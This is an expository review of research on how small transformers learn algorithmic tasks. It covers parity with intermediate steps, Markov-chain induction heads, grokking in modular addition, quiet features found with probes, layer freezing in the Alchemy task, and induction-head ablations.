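The simplest benefit of intermediate steps is that they shorten the next product. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) shows that, in a chain of parities, revealing the earlier steps reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit one, since the model already has one of the bits. The benefit can be much larger for longer parities. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers products of k bits, where k is a fixed fraction of the total n. Without intermediate targets, no iterative learner of the kind it studies can do meaningfully better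 than chance using polynomially many examples and queries in n. When trained in log₂ k stages, a transformer with log₂ k layers learns to give the answer directly with very small error, though the proof requires large batches and accurate gradients. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified one-layer transformer, which first learns a hidden parity with written steps and then gives the answer without them.

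A similar dependence appears in tasks without parities. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses training in which each new layer doubles the number of steps the model can follow. One update is enough to train a layer if the layers below already produce nearly correct results.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning the parity of all input bits with a chain of thought, and a much less favourable one without it. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the absence of a good guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail.

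*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) comes closest to a direct test in trained transformers. Small models trained to write out a chain solved parity perfectly on lists of 8 to 256 bits. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 49.3% and 50.9%, which is chance. Models that wrote no chain also solved the task in 15 of 18 runs when training supplied running targets along the input as well as the final answer. Models trained on the final answer alone reached only 66% on 8 bits and 50% on longer lists, and giving them meaningless filler tokens in place of the chain did not help. The written steps could therefore be replaced by running targets, but without some form of intermediate target these models did not learn parity within their training budget.

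## Counting single symbols before counting pairs: an early phase that may slow the later one

In the bit-product tasks, learning the simple terms of a staircase function sped up learning the harder ones, because both used the same bits. A simple early answer can also slow later learning. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example, from a task designed to study how induction heads form.

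The task uses Markov chains, which produce sequences of symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. With two symbols, A and B, two numbers define the chain: the probability that A follows A and the probability that A follows B. Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain at random for every training sequence, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely, so memorising one chain would not help with the next. The network, a small transformer with two attention layers, had to estimate the probabilities from the symbols it had seen so far in the sequence. Sequences were usually 100 symbols long, and most experiments used two or three symbols. Each training run took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

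### Three ways to predict the next symbol

The crudest strategy is to give every symbol the same probability. A better one is to count how often each symbol has appeared so far (the literature calls these counts unigrams). The best one is to look only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which amounts to counting pairs, or bigrams. If symbol i has been followed by another symbol Nᵢ times, and by symbol j in cᵢⱼ of those cases, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

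(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where k is the number of different symbols. The added 1 and k keep the estimate moderate when there are few observations.

In the sequence AAAABBAAAA, eight of the ten symbols are A, so the single-symbol strategy gives A a probability of 80%. The current symbol is A, and six of the seven earlier As were followed by A, so the pair strategy gives A a probability of (6 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 78%. The two answers are almost the same. The table adds two sequences for which they differ.

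| Sequence so far | Equal guesses: A next | Single symbols: A next | Pairs: A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAABBAAAA | 50% | 80% | 78% |
| AAAABBAAAAB | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| ABABABABAB | 50% | 50% | 83% |

The single-symbol answer approximates the right one because the long-run frequency of A is an average of the two correct predictions, weighted by how often each symbol is the current one:

P(A) = P(A) · P(A after A) + P(B) · P(A after B)

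The prediction from single-symbol counts tends to be close after a common symbol and further off after a rare one. In the alternating sequence, it is no better than guessing, although the pattern is obvious.

### The order in which the network learned them

Edelman and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of each strategy throughout training. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At first the network gave all symbols equal probability. Its predictions soon came close to those of the single-symbol strategy and stayed there for a long time, while the loss improved little. Then the loss dropped abruptly, and the predictions moved from the single-symbol strategy towards the pair strategy. The final loss was near the best possible. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although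 the length of the plateau varied.

Here, the early phase is single-symbol counting and the target capability is pair counting. One-layer transformers never got past the early phase, even with about eight times as much training. This fits a theoretical result, recounted in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), that a one-layer transformer cannot efficiently represent an induction head.

The finished two-layer network contained what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. As in an ordinary induction head, the first layer records the previous symbol at each position. But the second layer attends equally to every position whose recorded symbol matches the current one, so it estimates how likely each continuation is instead of copying one. In AAAABBAAAA, the last A attends to the seven positions that come after an A. Six of them hold an A and one holds a B, so the estimated probability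 that the next symbol is A is 6/7. This is the pair-count estimate without the small correction, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

### Why the second layer learns first

Counting single symbols requires a much simpler mechanism than counting pairs. If the second layer attends equally to all positions, the average of their contents gives the symbol frequencies, regardless of what the first layer has recorded.

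That last fact also explains why the first layer is slow to learn. Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two sets of weights. One set determines the share pⱼ of its attention that the first layer gives to the symbol j places back. The other is a table W. The entry W[a, b] says how strongly the second layer attends to a position with symbol b in its record when the current symbol is a. The model's score for a possible next symbol s is

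score(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ · W[current symbol, symbol at i − j]

where i runs over the positions that hold s. The shares pⱼ add up to 1. If all entries of W are equal, the inner sum is therefore the same whatever the shares are. Changing how far the first layer looks back has no effect on the predictions, so the gradient for the first layer is zero.

The second layer doesn't have to wait in the same way, because even an average of all earlier symbols from the first layer contains enough information to start adjusting W. For two symbols and long sequences, the first training step makes the entries for matching symbols about four times as large as the others. The first layer then receives a signal that is strongest for looking exactly one place back. After a second step, the model's output mixes pair counts and single-symbol counts, with about three times as much weight on the pair counts. The proof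 requires the second step to be much larger than the first, which fits the quick early drop in the loss and the long wait for the next drop.

The calculation also predicts that, during training, the first layer should temporarily give more weight to symbols an odd number of places back, though only a distance of one is useful in the end. In a two-symbol chain, the relation between symbols n places apart is proportional to λⁿ, where λ is positive if symbols tend to repeat and negative if they tend to alternate. The first layer's gain from looking n places back varies roughly as λⁿ⁺¹, which is positive for both kinds of chain when n is odd, but largely cancels out between them when n is even. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in the full transformer, which is some reason to trust the simplified model.

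After the first step, W contains two parts. One is equal everywhere and produces single-symbol counts. The other is extra weight on matching symbols, which gives the first layer its signal. In the proof, the equal part contributes nothing to the first layer's gradient, so a network could have a perfect single-symbol strategy and still have no signal to train its first layer. The fact that the second layer learns first in both cases therefore doesn't show that single-symbol counting prepares the way for pair counting.

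### Making single-symbol counts useless

Edelman and colleagues asked whether learning the simple solution, counting single symbols, helps or hinders learning to count pairs. To find out, they changed the training data so that counting single symbols offered no advantage.

The experiments in the first version of the paper used two symbols and a range of data distributions. At one end of the range, the probabilities for the next symbol were nearly the same after A as after B, so a network needed almost nothing beyond single-symbol counts. At the other end, the two sets of probabilities were approximate mirror images. If A followed A 80% of the time, it followed B about 20% of the time, and both symbols were equally common in the long run. Networks learned faster, and without long plateaus, when single-symbol counts were less useful. This comparison is confounded because pairs were also more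 informative in those cases, while at the first end there was hardly anything to learn about them.

The final version adds a better control. In the blocked run, networks trained only on doubly stochastic chains, in which the probabilities of moving into each symbol add up to 1, as do the probabilities of moving out of it. All symbols are then equally frequent in the long run, so counting them works no better than guessing. The control networks saw the same sequences plus extra ones in which the next symbol didn't depend on the current one. Counting single symbols is the best strategy for these extra sequences, which made up 25% of the mixture.

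The researchers plotted the loss against the number of doubly stochastic sequences seen, so at every point on the plot the control networks had trained on a third more data in total. They still took longer to learn pair counting. The researchers' post about the work shows the comparison averaged over ten random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. The chains in this experiment have three symbols according to the paper and four according to the post. Both show the gap as a pair of curves without quantifying the speed-up, though the paper calls the blocked networks "much faster".

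The block seems to have worked. The single-symbol plateau disappeared, the loss dropped abruptly once instead of twice, and the trained network's attention pattern was that of an induction head. The blocked networks did well when tested on the original distribution of chains, in which symbol frequencies vary freely, even though they had trained on only a small part of it. The control networks ended with a slightly lower loss, so the extra sequences improved the final result a little while delaying it.

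Single-symbol counting is therefore not a required stepping stone to pair counting in this setting. The negative delay suggests that it hinders pair counting. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

### Did the new data make pairs easier to learn?

Changing the data to remove an early strategy can also change how much the later one helps. For two symbols and long sequences, pair counting lowers the loss below that of single-symbol counting by an average of about 0.08 nats on the original chains and about 0.19 nats on doubly stochastic chains. If the researchers had only compared networks trained on the two distributions, this difference alone could have explained the faster learning.

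The mixture control deals with that problem because both groups saw the same doubly stochastic sequences, but it doesn't show why the extra sequences caused a delay. They may have drawn the networks into the single-symbol phase, as Edelman and colleagues suspected. But they also diluted the training signal, because an average of only 48 of the 64 sequences in each training step of the mixture contained anything to learn about pairs. The control networks took a third more steps to see the same doubly stochastic sequences, which may not have fully compensated for the dilution. The extra sequences also pushed the networks towards ignoring the current symbol, which they need to use to count pairs.

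A second control could separate these explanations by using extra sequences of independent, equally likely symbols, like fair coin tosses. These sequences would dilute the signal just as much, and the current symbol would be just as irrelevant, but counting single symbols wouldn't help. If pair counting formed as late as it did with the original mixture, the single-symbol phase would not be causing the delay. If it formed sooner, the evidence that the phase causes the delay would be much stronger.

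In their simplified model, Edelman and colleagues found that almost all of the signal in the first training step came from sequences for which single-symbol counting is optimal, and almost all of the signal in the second came from the doubly stochastic ones. In theory, then, the extra sequences should help the second layer get started. For two symbols, a calculation in the first version gives a partial answer about whether they do. When single-symbol counts are useless, the second layer's initial signal is weaker in long sequences, but all of it goes to the entries for matching symbols. The first layer also loses an initial push towards looking at the current position, which would have favoured single-symbol counting. One coefficient in this calculation is infinite, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

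So the altered data made pairs more valuable but weakened the first signal for them. The theory covers only two steps of a simplified model, while the experiment followed full transformers until they had learned the task, so the experiment is better evidence about which data lead to faster learning. But it can't show that the phase itself caused the delay, rather than the data that produce the phase.

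### Places where training slows down

The long plateau can be explained without assuming that the network gains anything from it. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied chains in which the next symbol may depend on several previous ones. An n-gram strategy predicts the next symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it, so single-symbol counting has n = 1 and pair counting has n = 2. They proved that the simpler strategies are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero. Training moves the weights in proportion to the gradient or a rescaled version of it, so it can spend a long time near such a point.

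The argument starts from a formula for the gradient with respect to a weight θ:

gradient = average of Σₛ [predicted P(s) − true P(s)] · [change in log predicted P(s) per unit of θ]

The first bracket is the prediction error, and the second is how much a small change in the weight would affect the prediction. Suppose the network has learned single-symbol counting perfectly. It still makes many errors, giving A too much probability after some symbols and too little after others. But near this solution, a small change in any one weight changes the predictions in the same way whatever the current symbol is. The errors cancel when averaged over all current symbols, so no small change looks like an improvement.

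The weights that could fix the errors are present but inactive. In the construction that Varre and colleagues analysed, when the simple strategy doesn't need a head, that head outputs zero and the second layer gives its output zero weight. Changing only the output or only the weight has no effect, because the other is still zero. Training eventually leaves the plateau because of random variation between batches, or because the loss has downward curvature in a direction that changes both together.

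The theorem bounds the size of the gradient at these points by two terms. One depends on how far the counts in a sequence of length T are from the true probabilities. The other is roughly T√c · e^(−c), where c measures the size of the active attention weights. Both vanish only as sequences and weights grow without limit. For short sequences, it is unclear which estimate a fully trained transformer computes. The proof uses a simplified transformer and describes the loss around certain points, but does not show that training must visit them.

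Their experiments suggest that it often does. They trained the simplified transformer on chains with five symbols in which the next symbol depended on the previous two. At first, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous symbol, which is enough for pair counting. Then one head shifted its attention to the symbol two places back, giving the network all the information it needed. In a task that required the previous three symbols, the loss plateaued at levels that matched those of the simpler strategies.

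None of this implies that the network has to stop at the simpler solution. A near-stationary point slows any training run that comes close to it, whether or not the weights learned there are useful later. The network reaches single-symbol counting first because it is easy to learn and improves predictions at once. On doubly stochastic data, single-symbol counting makes the same predictions as equal guessing, so it brings no such improvement. That removes one of the places where training could stall, though the other may remain. With eight symbols and sequences of 100, the symbols were almost equally common and Edelman and colleagues could not see a separate single-symbol phase, but the loss still had a plateau before the final drop.

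The starting weights also matter. Varre and colleagues point out that *Unveiling Induction Heads*, a 2024 analysis of the same kind of task, began with different heads already attending to different positions. This setup, combined with training in three separate parts, eliminated the stages. It is another way to reach the target capability without the early phases, although it supplies by hand part of what the network would otherwise have to learn.

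Researchers still disagree about how general such explanations are. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that theories in which training moves from one near-stationary point to the next have needed strong assumptions, such as extremely small starting weights. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) extends this analysis to several attention heads learning together. It argues that freezing some weights to impose stages would hide part of the process, because where the heads attend and what they pass on develop jointly.

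### Longer patterns, and what remains of the simple counts

In chains where the next symbol depends on the previous two, pair counting is itself an early phase. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads per layer on such chains, and the networks first guessed all symbols equally, then counted single symbols, then pairs, then triples. The researchers did not repeat the blocking experiment on these chains, so their results don't show whether pair counting helps or hinders the learning of triples. Their networks with one head per layer did not reach a low loss, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the extra heads were necessary, but they cite later work showing that one head can be enough if training is long enough.

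Recent work has also revised the account of how the finished mechanism works. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) still describes a progression from equal guesses to single symbols and then pairs. But *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) argues that a trained induction head combines evidence from exact matches with evidence from contexts that match only partly, which gives a smoother estimate when exact matches are rare. In longer patterns, a partial match can amount to a simpler count. The trained network may therefore still use some of the information behind the early strategies, even if it no longer relies on them alone and could have learned the final strategy without learning them first.

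## Memorisation and hidden features in algorithmic tasks

In the Markov-chain task, a network's predictions show which strategy it is using. In other tasks, two strategies give the same answers on every training example, and only measurements inside the network can distinguish them. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). A network that trains on some of the possible sums can memorise them or learn a method that also works on the sums it hasn't seen. Small networks often memorise first. They fit the training examples perfectly but keep failing on the others for a long time, then quite suddenly get those right too. Power and colleagues reported this delay in 2022 and called it grokking.

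Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113. The main experiment used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training, or about 3,830. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through all the training examples), then rose to nearly 100%. Here, the early phase is memorisation, and the target capability is adding pairs that were absent from training.

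### How the finished network adds

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It turns a and b into sines and cosines, combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The number k is a frequency, and αₖ is its weight in the network. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two cosines gives the right answer a much higher total. The main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Networks with other random seeds used three or four, mostly different ones.

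Any table of scores can be written as a sum of waves, so researchers can delete chosen frequencies from the output and measure the loss again. In four networks with other seeds, deleting the key frequencies raised the test loss to at least 6.5, which is worse than the 4.7 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly lowered the loss, so any remaining memorised answers did not help the finished networks.

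### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same deletions to checkpoints from the whole of training, which gave them two measures:

restricted loss = the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the output

excluded loss = the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing

Restricted loss measures how well the network could do with the general method alone, and excluded loss measures how well it could do on the training examples without that method. The general method uses only five frequencies, which are removed when calculating excluded loss. Removing them has little effect on a memorised list of answers, because the list has no regular pattern and its waves are spread over many frequencies. If excluded loss is low, the network is still relying on memorised answers. If it rises while the ordinary training loss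 stays low, the network has come to rely on the general method for the same answers.

| Epochs in the main run | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | stays low | stays high | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | stays low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

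For about 8,000 epochs, the network's behaviour hardly changed while it shifted from recalling the training answers to computing them with the general circuit. Its test performance improved suddenly later, when it lost the memorised answers. The general circuit thus forms before performance improves and remains afterwards, while memorisation is temporary.

The two measures are limited in practice because the key frequencies are known only after training and differ from seed to seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, describes this as typical of such progress measures, which researchers derive from the finished mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also noted that they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. All five of their seeds finished memorising at around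 epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### Learning without the memorising phase

The deletions show that a finished network doesn't need its memorised answers, but not whether it needed them earlier in training. Testing that requires training networks that memorise less or not at all, and the easiest way is to provide more data. The table converts the percentages in Nanda and colleagues' experiments into numbers of examples.

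| Task | Training examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modulo 113, 10% or 20% of pairs | 1,280 or 2,550 | no grokking within 40,000 epochs |
| Modulo 113, 30% to 50% | 3,830 to 6,380 | memorises, generalises later |
| Modulo 113, 60% or more | 7,660 or more | generalises immediately |
| Modulo 401, 5% or 10% | 8,040 or 16,080 | memorises, never generalises |
| Modulo 401, 20% or 30% | 32,160 or 48,240 | generalises immediately |
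| Ordinary five-digit addition | 700 | memorises, generalises later |
| Ordinary five-digit addition | new ones at every step | generalises with no delay |

"Immediately" means that the training loss and the test loss fall together, sometimes after a plateau. This doesn't entirely rule out a short period of memorisation inside the network, because a loss curve can't show how the network gets its answers, though excluded loss could. The number of examples isn't the only thing that matters, since 7,660 were enough for the smaller modulus and 16,080 were too few for the larger one.

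The last row is the strongest evidence. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a network that gets new pairs at every step almost never sees the same one twice. Memorising the answers would not help it, yet it still learned to add. Nanda and colleagues found the same contrast in two other tasks, predicting repeated stretches of random tokens and picking out the one token in a sequence that belongs to a special set. Networks grokked when trained on only 512 examples, but not when they got new examples at every step. Memorisation is therefore not a required stepping stone in these tasks when data are plentiful.

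The case of scarce data is harder to judge because extra examples make memorising more difficult but also give the network more evidence about the general rule. A matched control would keep the same 3,830 pairs and discourage memorisation by some other means. Experiments on regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions during training) come closer because they leave the examples unchanged. Nanda and colleagues mostly used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay before generalisation. Without weight decay, the network memorised the examples but did not generalise, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not begin to form. So memorisation isn't sufficient for generalisation, though it may still contribute.

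They speculate that weight decay favours the general circuit once there are enough examples or the decay is strong enough, because each additional example makes the memorised solution more complex but leaves the general circuit's complexity unchanged. The results for modulo 53 fit this account. With only about 840 training pairs to memorise, networks never generalised at the usual weight decay, but they did when it was five times as strong. On this view, memorisation competes with the general circuit, and the penalty on weights moves the network from one to the other.

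Regularisation other than weight decay can also lead to grokking. Dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, did so in all three seeds when that share was 20% or 50%, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay and dropout favour spreading computation over many neurons, as the general circuit does, while the absolute-size penalty favours concentrating it in a few.

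Grokking also depends on the optimisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 result by Liu and colleagues, who could induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the overall size of the weights at the start of training, and who also found grokking outside algorithmic tasks. If test accuracy rises along with training accuracy when grokking is eliminated this way, the method removes the memorising phase more cleanly than adding data does, because the examples stay the same. Thilak and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that slingshots, a kind of instability in the optimiser, could produce grokking without explicit regularisation. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without any slingshots, so slingshots aren't necessary when the network has some other regularisation.

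Memorisation may even be a hindering phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis of modular addition to related mathematical operations, describes the general algorithm as heavily hampered by noise from the memorised one until cleanup. Nanda and colleagues also found that deleting everything but the key frequencies improved the network's performance, both during training and at the end. But this shows only that memorised answers hide the general circuit once it exists. Restricted loss could help test whether they also slow its formation. If the circuit forms sooner in a network that memorises less, with the same data and weight decay, then memorisation also delays learning.

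### Hidden features in ten tasks

Progress can be hidden even without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks that standard algorithms solve exactly: binary addition and multiplication, a majority vote among majorities, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, choosing activities that don't overlap, and five problems about graphs (networks of points and links), such as finding the shortest path. No network saw a training example more than once, so they had no memorising phase like the one in grokking.

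They trained many networks with different compute budgets and picked the best for each budget. In six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then dropped rapidly. Similar drops occurred within individual training runs. To find out what the networks had learned before the drop, the researchers listed intermediate results that the standard algorithms use and looked for them in the networks' activations. They used linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations to predict the answer to a question such as "is the carry 1?". They fitted the probes on 10,000 examples, tested them on another 1,000, and compared the results with those from untrained copies of the same networks.

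The probes detected several intermediate results while the loss was still flat. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features, as opposed to loud features, which appear during or after the drop in loss. Quiet features included the carry in addition and multiplication, and the queue of points still to visit in breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point. In the largest-sum task, one quiet feature was whether the previous number was negative.

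Binary addition shows why such a feature can be useless at first. Each bit of the answer is the parity of the two input bits in its column and the carry from the column before. As in the bit-product tasks, knowing only one of these three bits doesn't help to predict the answer when the inputs are random. A network can therefore get better at finding carries without improving its predictions. Naidu and colleagues give a similar explanation in general terms, pointing to the all-or-nothing nature of the tasks.

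### What removing the carry costs

To test whether a feature matters, they erased it from the network's internal state. If x is the list of activations at one position, and the probe computes w·x + b, the smallest change that leaves the probe completely undecided is

x* = x − [(w·x + b)/‖w‖²] w

As a control, they removed randomly chosen directions instead, 32 times, and averaged the results. The table gives the test loss for addition. "Next bit" is the bit of the first number that the network needs for the following column.

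| Feature and length of the numbers | Intact network | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, 16 bits | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Carry, 32 bits | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Carry, 64 bits | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Next bit, 16 bits | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Next bit, 32 bits | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
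| Next bit, 64 bits | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0032 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ablating the direction that the probe had found for the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss by about 0.031. The intact loss was so close to zero that the ratio to the control, 40 million, is misleading. Assuming that the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, as usual, the ablated network still gave the right token a probability of about 97% on a typical prediction. Guessing each bit at random would give a loss of 0.69. The network therefore used this direction but kept most of its ability without it, probably because information about the carry was also available elsewhere.

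The effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the particular network. Removing the next bit had no effect at 16 bits but made the network perform worse than random guessing at 32. The standard algorithm needs this bit at every length, so the 16-bit network presumably got it in a way the probe's direction didn't capture. On other tasks, the effects were in between. Removing the queue in breadth-first search raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.128, compared with 0.005 when a random direction was removed.

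These ablations show that trained networks need some features to perform the task. The carry became readable before the loss fell, and the successful network still relied on it, so it is another permanent part that forms early. But ablation can't show whether the network had to learn the carry that early, or in a form that a linear probe can read.

A blocking run could show whether the network needs the early carry signal to learn addition. At every training step, researchers would erase the carry from the network's activations, refitting the probes each time because the information might move to another direction. A control run would erase random directions instead. A network that adds correctly must still have the carry in some sense, because the two input bits and the correct output bit determine it. But the network might encode carries in a way that no linear probe detects, or learn them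 only when everything else is in place. If the blocked network learned to add as quickly as the control did, the early carry signal would be a resemblance rather than a stepping stone.

Such runs would be especially informative for features that fade. Many quiet features became harder to read again after the drop in loss. Naidu and colleagues suggest that networks with the largest budgets may have learned alternative representations, but they did not investigate this. The comparison is mostly between separate networks trained with different budgets, so it doesn't prove that any one network built a feature and then lost it. If some networks did, ablation at the end of training would be the wrong test, since the feature would already be gone.

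The features also did not always appear in the order the algorithm suggests. Some pairs appeared at the same time, although one feature depends on the other in the standard procedure. In breadth-first search, features for later positions in the answer appeared before those for earlier ones. A textbook algorithm therefore does not reliably show which early features a network needs.

### Freezing layers in the Alchemy task

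In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) intervened during training on another artificial task. They used Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions change the properties of stones. Each round has eight stones, which form the corners of a cube, and three pairs of opposite potions. Each pair moves a stone back and forth along one direction of the cube. The stones and the effects of the potions change from round to round.

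In the main experiment, the prompt showed every effect of two potion pairs and then asked about the third. Without that third pair, the cube falls into two halves of four stones each. The right answer is always the query stone's neighbour in the other half. The network was a transformer with four layers and about 2 million weights, and it had to choose among all 108 stones that can occur in the game. Saha and colleagues split its accuracy into three factors:

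P(right stone) = P(one of the eight) × P(correct half, given one of the eight) × P(right stone, given correct half)

The network learned to choose one of the round's eight stones by about epoch 100. Guessing among them gives 12.5% accuracy (1 × 1/2 × 1/4). By about epoch 240 it could find the right stone if it chose the correct half, but it still did so no more than about half the time. It learned to choose the correct half by about epoch 320.

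The network could find the exact stone before it could find the half because each stone has a reward value, and the rules restrict which values can be next to each other. For example, a stone worth 15 has only stones worth 1 next to it, and just one of those neighbours is in the other half. The network first learned to favour stones with a plausible value. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own half, so this shortcut temporarily made the network worse at choosing the correct half. When the researchers hid all reward values from trained networks, accuracy fell below 10%.

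They then tested how long each layer had to keep learning. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, froze either one of its four transformer layers or its embedding (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers), and let everything else continue training. They did this at 10-epoch intervals from about epoch 10 to epoch 200, with three seeds, for about 300 runs in all. A stage counted as complete when its accuracy reached 95% and stayed there for a few epochs, and the delay was

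delay = completion epoch with the frozen layer − completion epoch in the normal run

Differences of up to 10 epochs counted as negligible, and a run that didn't finish within 1,000 epochs got a delay of 1,000.

Freezing a transformer layer soon after the network had learned to choose among the eight stones delayed both later stages. The network often learned to choose the correct half much later, or not at all within the budget, but learned to find the exact stone within the correct half only somewhat later. The effect shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers froze the layer later in training. Freezing the embedding had little effect on choosing the half and no noticeable effect on finding the exact stone. Saha and colleagues conclude that each layer has a plasticity window, a period during which it must remain trainable for the later stages to form.

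The averages are hard to interpret because they combine slow runs with failed ones. If two seeds are 20 epochs late and a third never finishes, the mean delay is 347 epochs, which is far from the delay in any of the runs. The last stage was also fragile without any freezing. In the researchers' search over training settings, every run completed the first two stages, but only about 7% went on to learn the correct half within 1,000 epochs. The freezing experiments started from settings that did succeed, but when so few runs learn a task, many kinds of disturbance may also prevent them from learning it. The embedding is also a weak control because it holds only a few thousand weights, counting about two dozen tokens with 256 numbers each, while each transformer layer has about half a million. Freezing half a million weights spread across several layers would be a better match.

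The experiments also covered longer potion sequences. In one version, the network was given single steps and had to combine them, and in the other it was given sequences of two to five steps and had to infer what a single potion did. Freezing transformer layers caused noticeable delays in both. The order of the stages was less stable. When the network had to break down five-step sequences, it completed the last stage in only about 13% of the runs in the search, and in some failed runs it learned the last two stages in reverse order.

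Freezing a layer after the first stage tests whether later learning needs the layer to keep changing, but not whether it needs the first stage, which has already happened. The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, controlled what a component contributed from the start of training. A more direct test for Alchemy would be to let the network choose only among the round's eight stones from the first epoch, so that it never has to learn to narrow down the 108. If it still learned the correct half at around epoch 320, learning to narrow the choice would have made no difference to the later stages.

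## Induction heads and function-vector heads: what ablation shows

In language models, the early phase is the period when induction heads form and the model learns to continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones, and that their abrupt formation causes the improvement in that ability early in training. If the heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a finished model should lose much of the ability when researchers ablate, or disable, them. Ablating a finished model cannot test whether the heads caused the improvement during training.

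### The measure behind the 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier tokens are to predict later in a text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary. A text's language and type are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token passage. Olsson and colleagues could instead have used few-shot accuracy, the share of right answers on tasks that the prompt specifies with a few examples. They preferred the difference in loss between the two positions because it covers every use of context and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

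Olsson and colleagues had their strongest evidence for small models, where they ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with only attention layers, induction heads produced almost all of the token-loss difference, both at the phase change and for the rest of training. For small models that also had feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights, so the case there rested mainly on timing. They also thought the claim was better supported for the phase change than for the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over while the token-loss difference stayed the same.

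The token-loss difference has some odd properties. After the phase change, it was about the same in every model with more than one layer, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. For example, a fall in loss from 3.0 to 2.6 in a small model and from 2.2 to 1.8 in a large one would both give a difference of 0.4. In the small attention-only models, disabling most of the other heads even raised the difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this made ordinary prediction worse and so left more room for context to improve it.

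### Scoring the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

They scored heads for induction with the probe that repeats a string of random tokens, using strings of 50 tokens. The induction score is the head's average attention to the correct earlier token over 1,000 such strings, scaled to between 0 and 1. It measures where a head attends but not what it outputs. Olsson and colleagues had found a head that helped with translation and scored 0.85 for this attention pattern but only 0.20 for copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that a score based on attention alone was worse than one that included the head's output at finding the training examples that promote induction.

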